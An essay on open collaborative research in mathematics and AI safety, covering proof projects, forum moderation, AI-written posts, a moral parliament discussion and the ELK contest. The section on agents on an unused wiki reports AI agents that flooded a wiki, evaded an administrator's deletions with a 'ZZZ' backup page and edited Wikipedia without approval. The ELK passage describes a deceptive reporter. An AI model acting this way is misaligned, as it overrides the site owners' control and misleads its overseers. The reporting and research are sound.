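1. In a finite magma that obeys law 677, people can cancel on the left, so y ◇ a = y ◇ b means that a = b.
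2. Suppose that y ◇ x = x for some y. Law 677 then becomes x = y ◇ (x ◇ (x ◇ y)). Since x is also y ◇ x, cancelling y gives x = x ◇ (x ◇ y).
3. Law 677 with x in place of y gives x = x ◇ (x ◇ ((x ◇ x) ◇ x)). Comparing this with step 2 and cancelling x twice gives y = (x ◇ x) ◇ x.
4. Substituting this into y ◇ x = x gives law 255.

The computer had proved that an implication holds under certain conditions. A counterexample therefore had to contain an element x for which no y gives y ◇ x = x, so after a day of discussion people also knew what to look for.

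Finding a counterexample took two more years. Participants ruled out several kinds of magma and wrote search programs, and Rudi Schneider maintained a public database of examples. At a workshop in early 2026, David Renshaw and George Tsoukalas constructed more examples with some help from AI. On 7 December 2026, a participant announced a 377-element counterexample found using AI. *Finite-case Equational Theories Project complete!* (theHigherGeometer, 2026) reports that others, with as few as 197 elements, followed within hours. It is unclear how much the AI search relied on the examples people had collected.

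### The Busy Beaver Challenge

An earlier project also used a proof assistant to settle a very large number of cases. A Turing machine is a simple imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. Some machines stop when started on a blank tape, and others run forever. The fifth Busy Beaver value is the largest number of steps taken by any five-state, two-symbol machine that stops. By 1989, researchers knew of one that stops after 47,176,870 steps, but they didn't know whether another takes more steps before stopping.

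*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves the maximum number of steps that a five-state, two-symbol Turing machine can take before stopping, when started on a blank tape. The proof establishes whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops. According to the wiki of bbchallenge, the online community behind the project, participants completed the proof in June 2024 using the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. The result was the first new Busy Beaver value in more than 40 years.

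Several of the paper's authors appear under online names such as "mxdys" and "savask", which is not a problem when a program checks the proof. bbchallenge's *TMBR* (2026) reports that the ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing, a leading computer science conference, still accepted the paper.

Dividing the work may not be enough to find the sixth value. On 30 October 2026, according to bbchallenge, 608 six-state machines were still undecided, counting equivalent machines once. One of them, Antihydra, is a hard mathematical problem by itself. More contributors can help shorten the list, but settling the last machine may take a new idea.

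### Adding AI participants

Large language models contributed little to the Equational Theories Project. They helped people write code for the websites and complete routine lines in Lean. ChatGPT once guessed a set of rules for simplifying expressions, which participants then verified. But the models produced no useful new ideas for most of the difficult implications. Automated theorem provers, an older kind of program that searches for proofs mechanically, were much more useful.

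A small neural network trained on some of the project's answers predicted the others with 99.7% accuracy. Such predictions could help people decide what to try first, but about 66,000 of them were wrong. An AI competition on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, uses the same data. Entrants in the first stage only had to answer yes or no. In the second, they must give a proof or counterexample that Lean can check.

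By 2026, AI systems were much stronger, and several groups proposed including them as participants. *Polymath Plus AI* (Hajaj and Kaminer, 2026), written with the mathematician Gil Kalai, announced a pilot in April. Someone would post a problem on a blog, and AI agents would join the discussion in the comments. Under the proposed prompt, agents would write three or four paragraphs containing, for example, a new idea, a counterexample or a response to an earlier comment. This is close to Gowers's rule about small contributions, although AI systems have less need to follow it.

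Nissan Hajaj, a researcher at Google, described four possible stages. In the first, organisers set up the page by hand and AI agents find a way to comment. In the second, the agents get a software interface for taking part. In the third, AI systems would help moderate the site, and the fourth would add special tools and computing power. The organisers limited their pilot to the first two stages.

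The announcement did not commit the pilot to a particular problem. Kalai also announced the pilot on the polymath blog, in *Polymath News and AI* (2026), and mentioned a separate proposal by Gowers with "some AI component". Ten weeks later, the first commenter there advertised a supposed replacement for the Riemann hypothesis and described it as certified in Lean. Even with a formal proof, people would have to work out whether the theorem was relevant to the original question. The pilot appears to have produced no results by early December.

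Renaissance Philanthropy's *Polymath Plus* describes a separate project with a similar name, which would use AI to manage discussions, contribute ideas and verify proofs. Its team includes Gowers and Jason Dyer, who was a high school teacher when he took part in Polymath1. The description lists no results, so neither project is yet evidence for or against mixed groups of people and AI agents.

The ProofAtlas platform gives AI agents shared problems and records their failed attempts as well as their proofs. It lists about 770,000 lines of investigation and nine outcomes, including a Lean-checked proof of Sendov's conjecture, a long-standing claim about polynomials. The site credits that proof to one person, Lech Mazur, and lists the proof's acceptance review as still open. TheoremDB, another public workspace, also records attempts and credit but is at an early stage.

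### When finding and checking proofs are cheap

The major AI proofs of autumn 2026 came from small teams with strong models, not from open projects. Howlett reported in *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* that a mathematician compared one result to Deep Blue's victory over chess champion Garry Kasparov. In December, *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, reported two proofs of the VP versus VNP conjecture, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem.

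A small team can now also do the kind of work that suited a crowd in 2024. In *Proving at Scale for Universal Algebra*, Araújo, Hůla and colleagues studied semigroups, which are magmas that obey the associative law. For each one, they wanted either a finite list of laws from which all its other laws follow, or a proof that no such list exists. AI agents proposed the lists, searched for counterexamples and wrote the proofs, which Lean checked. This let five authors settle the question for all 17,282 semigroups with up to six elements. They chose targets, approved changes and restarted stalled agents, which took about 1,100 prompts over three months.

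Earlier open projects can also make later work easier. *Implication semilattice of 990 quadratic quasigroup equational laws* (2026) applied the methods of the Equational Theories Project to another collection of laws. This time a program could find a finite counterexample to every false implication.

These results weaken the case for recruiting a crowd to search for proofs. If five people can start thousands of agents, another fifty volunteers add little unless they bring computing power or an approach that the agents would miss. Large groups still take part in such searches. Chiou reports in *Mathematicians use AI to find mysterious symmetries, solving decades-old problem* that amateurs and mathematicians raced in 2026 to complete all 25,000 cases of one inverse Galois problem, which asks for equations with given symmetries. But that problem was easy to divide, and future AI systems may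 finish similar ones quickly.

A crowd seems more likely to remain useful for choosing questions and examining what the answers mean. The Equational Theories Project grew out of a question on MathOverflow, a public website for mathematicians. Checking formal definitions also suits a crowd, for the same reasons that the public review of Deolalikar's paper did. AI systems can help check definitions too, but when they have also written them, it helps to have people look for mistakes that the systems might share.

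Understanding a proof can take longer than finding it. Bolan and colleagues worry that by using automated provers so early, they missed more interesting proofs that people could read. They also developed a substantial theory of law 854 that later turned out to be unnecessary because finite counterexamples settled the same questions, and they would not have developed it if they had found the counterexamples first. People can turn a computer's proof into something usable elsewhere through open discussion, as happened with law 677, but only if they stay interested after they know the answer.

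Attracting contributors to open projects may become harder. Part of the fun of Polymath8 was setting records, and an AI system that can do the same overnight takes some of that fun away. Some mathematicians are also leaving universities for AI companies, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). An AI system could also use years of public discussion to finish a problem, and the people who wrote it might get no credit. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes the Leiden Declaration, in which 16 mathematicians called on researchers to disclose their use of AI and properly credit earlier work.

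AI safety researchers could use the same methods for problems they can state formally, though many alignment proposals have no formal statement. For example, an AI system might prove a theorem about the off-switch problem, and Lean could check the proof. People would still have to decide whether the agent in the theorem resembles a real AI system. An open group could examine the theorem's assumptions and look for realistic cases that violate them, which might be a better use of its time than searching for the proof.

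## Rules, moderation and quality control on AI safety forums and wikis

The forums and wikis where people publish proposals for aligning AI systems depend on moderators and readers for quality control. No program can check whether such a proposal would work, whereas mathematicians can use Lean to check a stranger's proof.

### From the Agent Foundations Forum to the Alignment Forum

The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum opened around 2015 for technical work on problems such as those in the research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California. Like MathOverflow, it admitted people in stages. Newcomers could post links to their own writing elsewhere, but only full contributors could see a link until enough of them liked it to make it public. Administrators let people who had linked to good original work post and comment directly.

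The AI Alignment Forum replaced it in 2018. The team behind LessWrong, a much larger forum about reasoning and AI, opened a beta version on 10 July and launched the site on 29 October. Arnold (2018), in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org beta*, explained that members should be able to have a focused technical discussion while newcomers could still read and discuss it elsewhere. The two sites share accounts, and MIRI's *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018) describes how work moves between them:

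1. A member posts on the Alignment Forum, and the software copies the post to LessWrong.
2. LessWrong users can comment on the copy. Only members can comment on the Alignment Forum itself, and their comments also appear on LessWrong.
3. A member who thinks a LessWrong post or comment is good enough can promote it to the Alignment Forum.
4. The author of a promoted post can then answer members' comments on it there, and can start to earn Alignment Forum karma and vote with it.
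5. Someone whose work members often promote may receive full membership.

The forum had about 50 to 100 members who could post without review and promote other people's work, according to its 2021 FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* Usually several existing members had to be excited about a person's work before that person became a member, because each new member could also decide what others saw. Working on alignment professionally was not enough. An independent board that included representatives of the main alignment research organisations oversaw major decisions.

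By then, several hundred researchers had written about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, or roughly two posts and eight comments a day. Many of them must have contributed without full membership. Before the launch, 34 invited users had predicted that together they would write about one post and three comments a day. The comparison is loose because many other people contributed later, but it suggests that the forum stayed active despite the restrictions.

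From August 2021, non-members could submit work directly to the Alignment Forum and wait a few days for a decision. Before that, they had to post on LessWrong and hope that a member noticed.

### What the votes measure

LessWrong gives more weight to votes from users with more karma. When the team introduced strong votes in 2018, a new user's vote was worth one point. A user with 1,000 karma could give two points with a normal vote and six with a strong one, and at 25,000 karma a strong vote was worth ten. The Centre for Effective Altruism moved its forum to LessWrong's software, and that forum also weights votes by karma.

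Giving more voting weight to users whose earlier posts were upvoted makes it harder for a crowd of new accounts to push up a bad post. It also gives those users more influence over what later readers see. If the readers who upvoted them share a mistaken assumption, a post that challenges it starts at a disadvantage. An early vote from an established user might make this worse, since a single random upvote raised comments' final scores by 25% in Muchnik, Aral and Taylor's experiment.

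LessWrong later added a second vote on comments, for agreement. A reader can upvote a comment they think more people should see and still mark that they disagree with it. Only the original vote changes the author's karma or the order of the comments. In Polymath1, readers used the same thumbs-up for useful comments and comments they merely liked.

If a forum has only one kind of vote, readers might bury an objection to a popular alignment proposal even when most of them think it is worth answering, because they also think it is wrong. Separate votes for quality and agreement can keep the objection near the top while its negative agreement score shows that most voters disagree. This works only if people judge the two separately, and a high agreement score still doesn't establish that a claim is true.

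### LessWrong's rules for newcomers

LessWrong used to let in most contributions that were earnest and reasonably well written. Moderators often approved a bad first post and downvoted it. In *LW moderation my current thoughts and questions* (2023), a moderator sorted contributions into levels, starting with spam at level 0 and anything written by a human at level 1. The site had been approving level 2 and above, and the moderator thought any standard from level 3 to level 5 was plausible, depending on how many new people were arriving.

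The team then began to reject more first submissions and to publish what it rejected, usually with a reason. *Rejected Content Section* (2023) explains why. If moderators approve a weak post, readers can correct the moderators' judgement, but many of them waste time on it. Blocking the post saves that time, but if the moderators are wrong, nobody else would know. A public list of rejections lets anyone look for mistakes.

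Under the current rules, a moderator reads every new user's first post or comment before it appears. The standard reasons for rejection include:

- introductory or low-quality material about AI;
- no response to earlier discussion of the topic;
- muddled reasoning;
- an opening that does not explain the main point.

LessWrong's moderators expect submissions about AI to be well reasoned and to make a new point, bring new evidence or build on earlier discussion. They advise newcomers to write something short first, so that they don't spend weeks on an essay with a basic flaw. *New User's Guide to LessWrong* explains the site's culture, but users don't have to read it before posting.

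New users also start with limits on how often they can post. During the 2023 discussion, a team member proposed in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* a default of one comment a day and one post a week until readers had upvoted the person a little. Such a limit is easy to enforce, but it would have made a Polymath discussion with twenty comments a day difficult, since a newcomer who asked a question in the morning could not reply to the answer until the next day.

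### Screening a thousand submissions

Even a careful moderator will accept a lot of weak work when good submissions are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 submissions are valuable, and the moderator correctly judges 90% of the valuable ones and 90% of the rest. The moderator accepts 18 valuable submissions and 98 of the other 980, so only about one in six accepted submissions is valuable.

A second reviewer can help in several ways. This table assumes that the reviewers are equally good and make their mistakes independently.

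| Procedure | Reviews | Accepted | Valuable ones accepted | Valuable ones lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer reads everything | 1,000 | 116 | 18 (16% of those accepted) | 2 |
| A second checks what the first accepted, and both must accept | 1,116 | 26 | 16.2 (62%) | 3.8 |
| A second rereads what the first rejected, and either can accept | 1,884 | 206 | 19.8 (10%) | 0.2 |
| Two read everything, and a third settles disagreements | 2,180 | 47 | 19.4 (41%) | 0.6 |

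A second review of only the accepted submissions is worth the time. If each review takes fifteen minutes, this adds 29 hours to the first reviewer's 250 and removes about nine in ten of the weak posts that got through, but it also loses nearly two more valuable submissions. Reviewing the rejected submissions again takes 221 extra hours and recovers fewer than two valuable ones, along with 88 weak ones.

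The Alignment Forum resembles the arrangement that takes fewer resources. LessWrong's moderators make a first selection, and a member who promotes a post acts as a second reviewer. Unlike in that arrangement, members look only at posts that catch their attention.

Reviewers' mistakes are probably not independent. People who have read the same essays may all admire arguments in a familiar style and dismiss those in an unfamiliar one. Suppose half of the 98 weak submissions that fooled the first reviewer would fool anybody on the team. A second check then leaves about 54 of them instead of 10, and only 23% of the accepted work is valuable. A reviewer from another field might therefore be more useful than a second moderator, even if slightly less accurate.

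The numbers also support the moderator's point about inflow. If submissions rise to 5,000 and the number of valuable ones stays at 20, a single reviewer who is as accurate as before accepts 516, of which only 18 are valuable, so readers see a much worse forum.

### Newcomers who do not come back

An author whose good post is wrongly rejected may never submit another, so the forum can also lose the posts they would have written later. If moderators wrongly reject two authors who would each have written five more good posts, the forum loses twelve good posts.

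The best-known evidence that quality control can drive away well-meaning newcomers comes from Wikipedia, where the number of active editors grew rapidly until 2007 and then declined. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2013) examined newcomers' first edits and separated people who were trying to help from vandals. They found that experienced editors and their software were rejecting more of the well-meant edits, and that the people who made those edits became less likely to stay. A fall in the quality of newcomers did not explain the decline.

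Wikipedia built these controls because growth brought more vandalism. Programs could undo an edit within seconds, and other tools let an editor reject a change and send a standard warning with a few clicks. Halfaker and colleagues also found that the written rules had become harder to change, especially for newer editors. The controls protected Wikipedia's articles but discouraged some people who would have later maintained the articles.

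This was an observational study, so people whose edits were rejected may have differed in other ways from those who stayed. A later experiment by Morgan and Halfaker addressed part of the problem by inviting randomly chosen newcomers to the Teahouse, a friendly place to ask questions. Those invited were more likely to continue editing.

Newcomers to LessWrong often submit a long essay about AI, which is more likely to have something seriously wrong with it than a small first edit to Wikipedia, such as correcting a date. LessWrong's moderators argue that their system is kinder than the old one because authors get quick feedback from the team instead of downvotes from many strangers. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it by comparing how many promising newcomers return under each system. The stock message in LessWrong's moderation log, that a contribution doesn't quite meet a particularly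 high bar, does not help an author much by itself.

Critics have complained that the Alignment Forum is hard to enter as well. One asked what the standards for promotion were, whether an author could do anything except post and wait, and what to do if a good post was overlooked. Another user replied that people should read the FAQ pinned to the forum's front page. The critic had a point, though, since the direct submissions that began in 2021 were meant to address this problem.

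The advice for newcomers has also caused trouble. One commenter, who became interested in alignment in late 2021, followed the FAQ literally and began with *Embedded Agency* because it came first on the list. The series is about agents that are part of the world they reason about. The commenter found it a confusing introduction and did not realise there was much else to read. Another commenter noted that the list had nothing on interpretability.

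A more serious charge is that the forums are insular and admit only people who share their assumptions. After being rejected, one newcomer to LessWrong asked how many other people with unusual views had been turned away. The published list of rejections partly answers this question, but finding mistaken rejections in it is slow. In the example above, a reader would have to go through about 440 rejected submissions to find one valuable one. Most rejected authors who blame the moderators' assumptions are probably wrong about their own work, but a few will be right.

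### Text written by AI

A long, clearly written essay used to be some evidence that its author had thought about the subject. Moderators can no longer rely on this because people can now produce such essays with AI in almost no effort. The LessWrong team has reported receiving about a dozen obviously AI-written posts a day. Moderators spent 5 to 15 minutes a day skimming and rejecting them, or roughly a minute per post. If a fair reading of the ideas in each post took an hour, moderators would need about twelve hours a day.

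The published figures on rejections are incomplete. A critic of the site's policy counted 507 accepted posts in February 2026. Software made most of the rejections for AI writing, so the critic found only about a dozen manual ones in six months.

First-time writers on LessWrong may not use any AI-written text, according to *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*. Established users who used AI for writing assistance originally had to spend at least a minute on every 50 words and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. The moderators later admitted that these rules had amounted to a ban, which they enforced mostly on new users and very inconsistently on everyone else.

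*New LessWrong editor also an update to our LLM policy* (2026) replaced those rules. Established users may now publish AI-written text if they put it in a labelled block that names the model. Software rejects a post if its unlabelled text scores too high on an AI detector, whoever wrote it. Text lightly edited by AI needs no label, but text in which AI has rewritten several sentences in a row does. People who aren't fluent in English can write in their own language and have an AI system translate the text word for word.

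The moderators' main reason is that readers treat a post as testimony. If an author writes that a result surprised them or that they are confident in a claim, readers take this as evidence of what someone with particular knowledge thinks. An AI system can add such a phrase without the author noticing, and a reader who asks about the stated confidence may learn that the author doesn't have it.

Some established users objected. One researcher dictates drafts, has an AI system tidy them in the researcher's own style, and edits the result. The researcher worried that a label would make readers dismiss carefully written posts as junk. Oliver Habryka, who leads the LessWrong team, replied that light editing of a transcript needed no label and that the posts in question were fine. Another user, who had written two-thirds of a long series this way, defended the method. That user later reported that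 the cleaned-up transcripts were basically useless to other readers, and was rewriting nearly every sentence by hand.

Another critic worried about research done mainly by AI. Someone who guided an AI system to a good alignment result would then also have to persuade people to read something with an AI label. A moderator replied that the policy restricts writing, not research, and doubted that the models of early 2026 could do alignment research largely by themselves. Models have since become much better at research, so the objection is stronger now. As a compromise, the person could write a short account of the result in their own words and explain how they checked it.

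The Effective Altruism Forum used to ask authors to disclose their use of AI, but some disclosed trivial uses, while others claimed to have substantially edited posts they had barely changed. In July 2026 its moderators began labelling posts automatically, based on scores from the AI detector Pangram. The labels don't depend on authors' honesty, but posts are now mislabelled when the detector makes a mistake.

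Other sites have had the same problem. In November 2025, SocArXiv, a server for social science papers, stopped accepting most new papers about AI for about three months. Its director, Cohen (2026), explained that the pause was meant to ease the pressure on moderators and give them time to write a policy. An alignment forum could hardly do the same, because AI is its main subject.

### Wikis for explanations

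On a forum, an argument stays as its author wrote it, so a newcomer may have to read ten posts to learn how the discussion ended. A wiki can keep one current explanation if enough people maintain it.

Arbital was the most ambitious attempt to do this for alignment. Alexei Andreev and others started building it in 2015 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who wrote many of its alignment pages. It was meant to improve on Wikipedia by explaining the same idea in different ways for readers with different backgrounds. For example, readers of its guide to Bayes's rule answered questions about what they already knew, and their answers determined which explanation they got.

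The project ended in 2017. In a post-mortem the following year, Andreev wrote that the team had moved from explaining mathematics to building a discussion platform, and that neither version attracted enough people. A site like this needs writers who understand a subject and enjoy explaining it to beginners. Such people are scarce, and they can also publish on their own blogs, where they keep their readers and the credit.

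Arbital's pages stayed online for several years after the project ended, but the site became slow and unreliable. In 2025 the LessWrong team and MIRI moved its public content to LessWrong's wiki. That wiki began in 2009 as a separate site. In 2020 the LessWrong team merged it with the forum's topic tags, so a page can now explain an idea and list the posts about it. Readers who come for the posts may notice a mistake on the page and correct it, which is less likely on a separate wiki.

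AISafety.info, which the science communicator Robert Miles started, answers newcomers' questions about AI safety. It grew partly out of questions from viewers of his YouTube channel. Volunteers and some paid writers draft the answers in shared documents, where outsiders can suggest changes and editors decide what goes live. Many people can easily share the work of writing short answers, and it is usually easier to check whether an explanation is accurate than whether a new proposal is right. Writing for the site therefore seems a better use of beginners' time than original research, though the answers need updating as the field changes.

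### Agents on an unused wiki

Wikis that let strangers edit also have to deal with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd, Kitts and colleagues, 2026) reported about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Most were on DSE wiki, a German-language site about 25 years old that had received 20 edits in the previous decade. Fortune (2026) described it as open to community edits, like Wikipedia.

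The agents first managed to write to the wiki on 24 May, and their activity jumped on 16 June. An administrator began deleting their pages in alphabetical order. On 19 June an agent noticed and made a backup page with a name starting with ZZZ so it would last longer. The edits nearly stopped on 22 June. Von Arx and colleagues think this was probably because OpenAI intervened.

The administrator had few good options, since deleting 18,000 posts at ten seconds each would take 50 hours. The Polymath wiki dealt with heavy spam in 2013 by making newcomers request an account, but this requires someone to answer the requests. A small wiki whose organisers have moved on could become read-only after a year without edits, which would protect its contents and let someone reopen it later.

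Larger sites have more people to enforce their rules. Wikipedia allows automated editing if the operator discloses it and community editors approve. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reported that OpenAI's agents tried to edit Wikipedia without disclosing their edits or getting approval. Data Phoenix's *Wikipedia bans LLM usage for article rewriting and generation* describes the volunteers' separate struggle with AI-written drafts, many of them plausible but full of invented facts. An open AI safety project that welcomes useful agents would need similar rules, including a named person responsible for each agent and a way to stop it quickly.

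### Paid reviewers

Forum comments often come quickly and from experts, but nobody has to write them, so a post can receive fifty comments on its introduction and none on its main theorem. LessWrong tries to correct for this with an annual review, in which users reconsider posts from an earlier year and vote on them again, though they still choose which posts to examine.

Alignment Journal, which opened to submissions in 2026, assigns quality control to particular people. It pays its reviewers, with a bonus for early reviews, and publishes a summary of the reviews with every paper. Authors can submit a preprint at any time and in any format. Its senior editors include Vanessa Kosoy and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who both work on alignment theory. Its advisers include Paul Christiano and Scott Aaronson.

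The journal is more closed than a forum in that authors send it finished papers. But it lists papers under review and invites readers to nominate themselves as reviewers, so an outsider with the right knowledge can help check them. The published summary could help readers who can't follow a proof see whether the reviewers had checked it or only found the topic interesting.

Paying reviewers does not guarantee that enough will sign up. One list of four papers under review had three of its nine reviewer places filled, although some of the papers may have been new. Reviewers can also check a theorem much more reliably than they can judge whether its assumptions fit future AI systems. Two paid experts may miss the same problem with those assumptions as two unpaid moderators, and a reader from outside the field could notice it instead.

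## AI safety cases: conceptual and mathematical problems

In September 2014, members of LessWrong tried using the Polymath rules to work out how to act when you don't know which moral theory is right, a problem nobody had yet stated precisely. Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, started the trial with the post *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*. The problem comes from philosophy, but some participants had encountered it in AI research, where a designer might want to build one system's values from several conflicting sets.

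### A parliament of moral theories

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, proposed imagining a parliament in which each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to how probable you think it is. The delegates bargain and vote, and you do what they decide.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, later gave an example. Kira is choosing her dinner and is unsure which of four moral views is right. Her parliament has 100 delegates:

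| Dish | Only human welfare counts (40) | Vertebrates count too (30) | All animals count (10) | Never eat pork (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Allowed | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Linguine with clams | Wrong | Allowed | Wrong | Allowed |
| Lentil curry | Wrong | Wrong | Allowed | Allowed |

If Kira followed the view she finds most probable, she would order the pork pie. If she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, she would order the linguine, which half the delegates allow. But 60 delegates strongly oppose the pie and 10 strongly oppose the clams, while nobody strongly opposes the curry. Newberry and Ord think the delegates would most plausibly agree on the curry, even though many would prefer something else.

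Under ordinary majority voting, 51 delegates could ignore the other 49. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes always wins. This belief gives even a large majority a reason to bargain with a small minority.

Bostrom called the model a kind of metaphor and said it left many questions open. For example, it had no rule for setting the agenda and no full account of which negotiating tactics to forbid.

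### Objections from the participants

Dewey asked what properties a good version of the model should have, exactly how the delegates should negotiate, and whether any rival approach was provably worse. He asked people to work in small public steps, as in a Polymath project, and set up a separate thread for comments on the experiment itself.

One commenter imagined a parliament with a single decision to make, in which 51 delegates think option A is slightly better than option B and 49 think A is vastly worse. The 49 have nothing to trade, so A wins. The commenter thought the model should account for how strongly delegates feel. Others suggested that delegates could negotiate before they know which decisions will come up, or that the agenda could include dummy bills so that everyone always has something to trade.

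Owen Cotton-Barratt, who was working on moral uncertainty with Ord and William MacAskill, gave another reason to negotiate in advance. Suppose you find three theories equally probable, and they rank three options like this:

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | A | B | C |
| Theory 2 | B | C | A |
| Theory 3 | C | A | B |

If only A and B are available, the parliament chooses A, because two of the three theories rank it above B. It likewise chooses B over C and C over A, so its preferences form a cycle. Newberry and Ord later called this a major theoretical defect. The cycle disappears if the parliament decides everything in your life at once, but nobody could work out what such a parliament would do.

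Bostrom's trick can also select an option that most delegates strongly oppose. Suppose eight theories, with 11 delegates each, strongly oppose option X. They all find the same eight alternatives acceptable, but each has a different favourite among them. A ninth theory, with 12 delegates, favours X. The 88 opponents believe the lottery will decide the outcome, so they see no reason to combine their votes, and X wins with 12. A commenter described this kind of case in 2014, but Newberry and Ord kept the trick in 2021 without discussing the problem.

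Eliezer Yudkowsky worried that a delegate could gain influence by threatening to support something terrible, so the delegates must not negotiate quite like real people. He asked whether any form of negotiation would match the right answer or only approximate it awkwardly. Someone replied that if people could define a score for the right answer, they would already have solved the problem.

A participant in two workshops in Boston raised the objection closest to AI safety. If an AI system with a parliament of values is designing a more powerful successor, a majority could vote to build one that represents only the majority's values, permanently shutting out the others. Participants tried several voting systems and found none that reliably prevented this. Someone suggested in reply that delegates might agree beforehand never to vote for such a successor, but a delegate who expected to be in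 the majority might refuse.

### Bargaining instead of voting

A commenter called badger suggested leaving out the votes and treating the delegates as parties to a negotiation. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard tool in economics, starts with what each side gets if the talks fail, known as the disagreement point. It then chooses the outcome that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. Someone replied that a natural disagreement point would be a lottery in which each theory gets its favourite option with probability equal to your confidence in that theory.

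Another participant asked whether the parliament was necessary, since you could instead put each theory's scores for the options on a common scale and add them up, weighted by the probability of each theory. Cotton-Barratt tested whether this would give the same answer as bargaining. In his example, you will face either a choice between A and B or a choice between C and D, with equal probability. You think theory 1 is twice as likely to be right as theory 2.

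1. Theory 1 prefers A to B by two points and C to D by one. Theory 2 prefers B to A by one point and D to C by two.
2. If you add the weighted scores, A easily beats B. C gets ⅔ × 1 and D gets ⅓ × 2, so they tie.
3. If the talks fail, theory 1 expects ⅔ × 1.5 = 1 point and theory 2 expects ⅓ × 1.5 = ½.
4. Suppose the theories agree on A in the first choice, and on C with probability y in the second. Theory 1 then expects 1 + y/2 and theory 2 expects 1 − y.
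5. Their gains are y/2 and ½ − y. The product is largest when y = ¼.

The bargainers would therefore choose D three times out of four, although adding the scores gives a tie. One participant first argued that the two sides should count equally, then posted a correction saying that if every delegate counts equally, the more probable theory has more weight. In Cotton-Barratt's example, this changes y to ⅓, which still favours D.

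This exchange worked much as Gowers had hoped. One person suggested a method, another supplied a missing part, a third party could check the example in a few minutes, and a mistake was found in public.

In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (2019, published in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2024), Greaves and Cotton-Barratt developed the same method, giving more weight to more probable theories, with the lottery as one possible disagreement point. They tentatively concluded that it was inferior to at least one version of adding up weighted scores, partly because its answer can depend on whether you consider decisions separately or together, and any choice between the two seems arbitrary. In *Wheeling and dealing* (2022), Plant explored a related approach in which each theory receives a share of your resources to bargain with.

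The 2019 paper credits Cotton-Barratt with the idea of applying Nash's solution. Its acknowledgements and references don't mention the thread, where badger had publicly suggested the idea in 2014. Cotton-Barratt may have had the idea before then.

### What the trial achieved

| Dewey's question | What the participants reached |
|---|---|
| What properties should the model have? | Several suggestions and known problems, but no agreed list |
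| How should delegates negotiate? | Several candidates, including vote trading and Nash bargaining, but no choice between them |
| Are any rivals provably worse? | No proof, but an example in which bargaining and adding scores differ |

The participants were good at finding problems with the model but did not produce a formal version of it. One described a parliament of 100 members voting on ten bills, asked whether the description was reasonable, and waited for replies before going on to negotiation. Others suggested improvements, such as starting with two members and two bills, but nobody worked out how the 100 members would vote.

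Nobody wrote a summary either, whereas Gowers and Tao often summarised progress in Polymath1. In 2019, an Effective Altruism Forum user who had already found the thread asked whether a thorough discussion of moral parliaments existed. At that point, people still cited Bostrom's blog post from ten years earlier most often.

The trial was a weak test of the Polymath method because it lacked sustained leadership. Finding objections also takes less commitment than building a theory, since a commenter can describe a bad case in a paragraph and leave. Somebody then has to decide which objections matter and change the model to address them.

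### Decision theory on LessWrong

Members of LessWrong made more lasting progress on decision theory, without a formal project. In March 2009, Vladimir Nesov posted a puzzle about a reliable predictor who tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. Once the coin has landed tails, paying loses you $100. But before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950.

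That August, Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory. An agent that follows it chooses the action that is best as judged from the start, across all the situations it might have faced, rather than first working out which situation it is in and choosing the best action there. It therefore pays the $100.

Dai published a correction six months later. Suppose somebody makes two copies of an agent, numbered 1 and 2, and pays only if one copy chooses A and the other B. In Dai's first version, each copy chose its action separately, so the two had no reliable way to choose differently. In the new version, the agent picks a complete plan, such as A for copy 1 and B for copy 2, and each copy follows its part.

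Other members wrote versions of the theory in mathematical logic. A 2014 paper used related ideas to study programs that cooperate by proving facts about each other's code, and MIRI included decision theory in its research agenda. The theory is still unfinished. In 2023, Dai listed its unsolved problems and argued that it had made decision theory look more puzzling than ever.

The small puzzles probably helped this work accumulate. A newcomer could apply a proposed theory to the coin puzzle and check whether it gave the answer its supporters wanted. A few people also stayed with the subject for years, so they remembered why earlier versions had failed. But this is a success picked in hindsight. Many other discussions on the same site led nowhere, and nobody has counted them.

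### The contest on eliciting latent knowledge

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded, offered prizes for ideas on another conceptual problem, eliciting latent knowledge. The aim is to get an AI system to answer simple questions honestly when it knows the answer and people can't check it.

Suppose an AI system guards a diamond that its owners watch through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens. The system may have worked out what happened, but the owners still see a diamond. They want to train a "reporter", a part of the system that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

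Researchers can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. Two different reporters would do equally well on those cases. One translates what the system knows into words, and the other says whatever a person watching the camera would believe. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that the training does not favor the truthful reporter.

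One contributor proposes a training method, and another responds with a counterexample, a case in which the method would produce the wrong reporter. In a discussion after the contest, one entrant described training many reporters and giving them strange inputs. The entrant reasoned that imitators of human beliefs should be more common than honest translators, so a reporter that behaved unusually was more likely to be honest.

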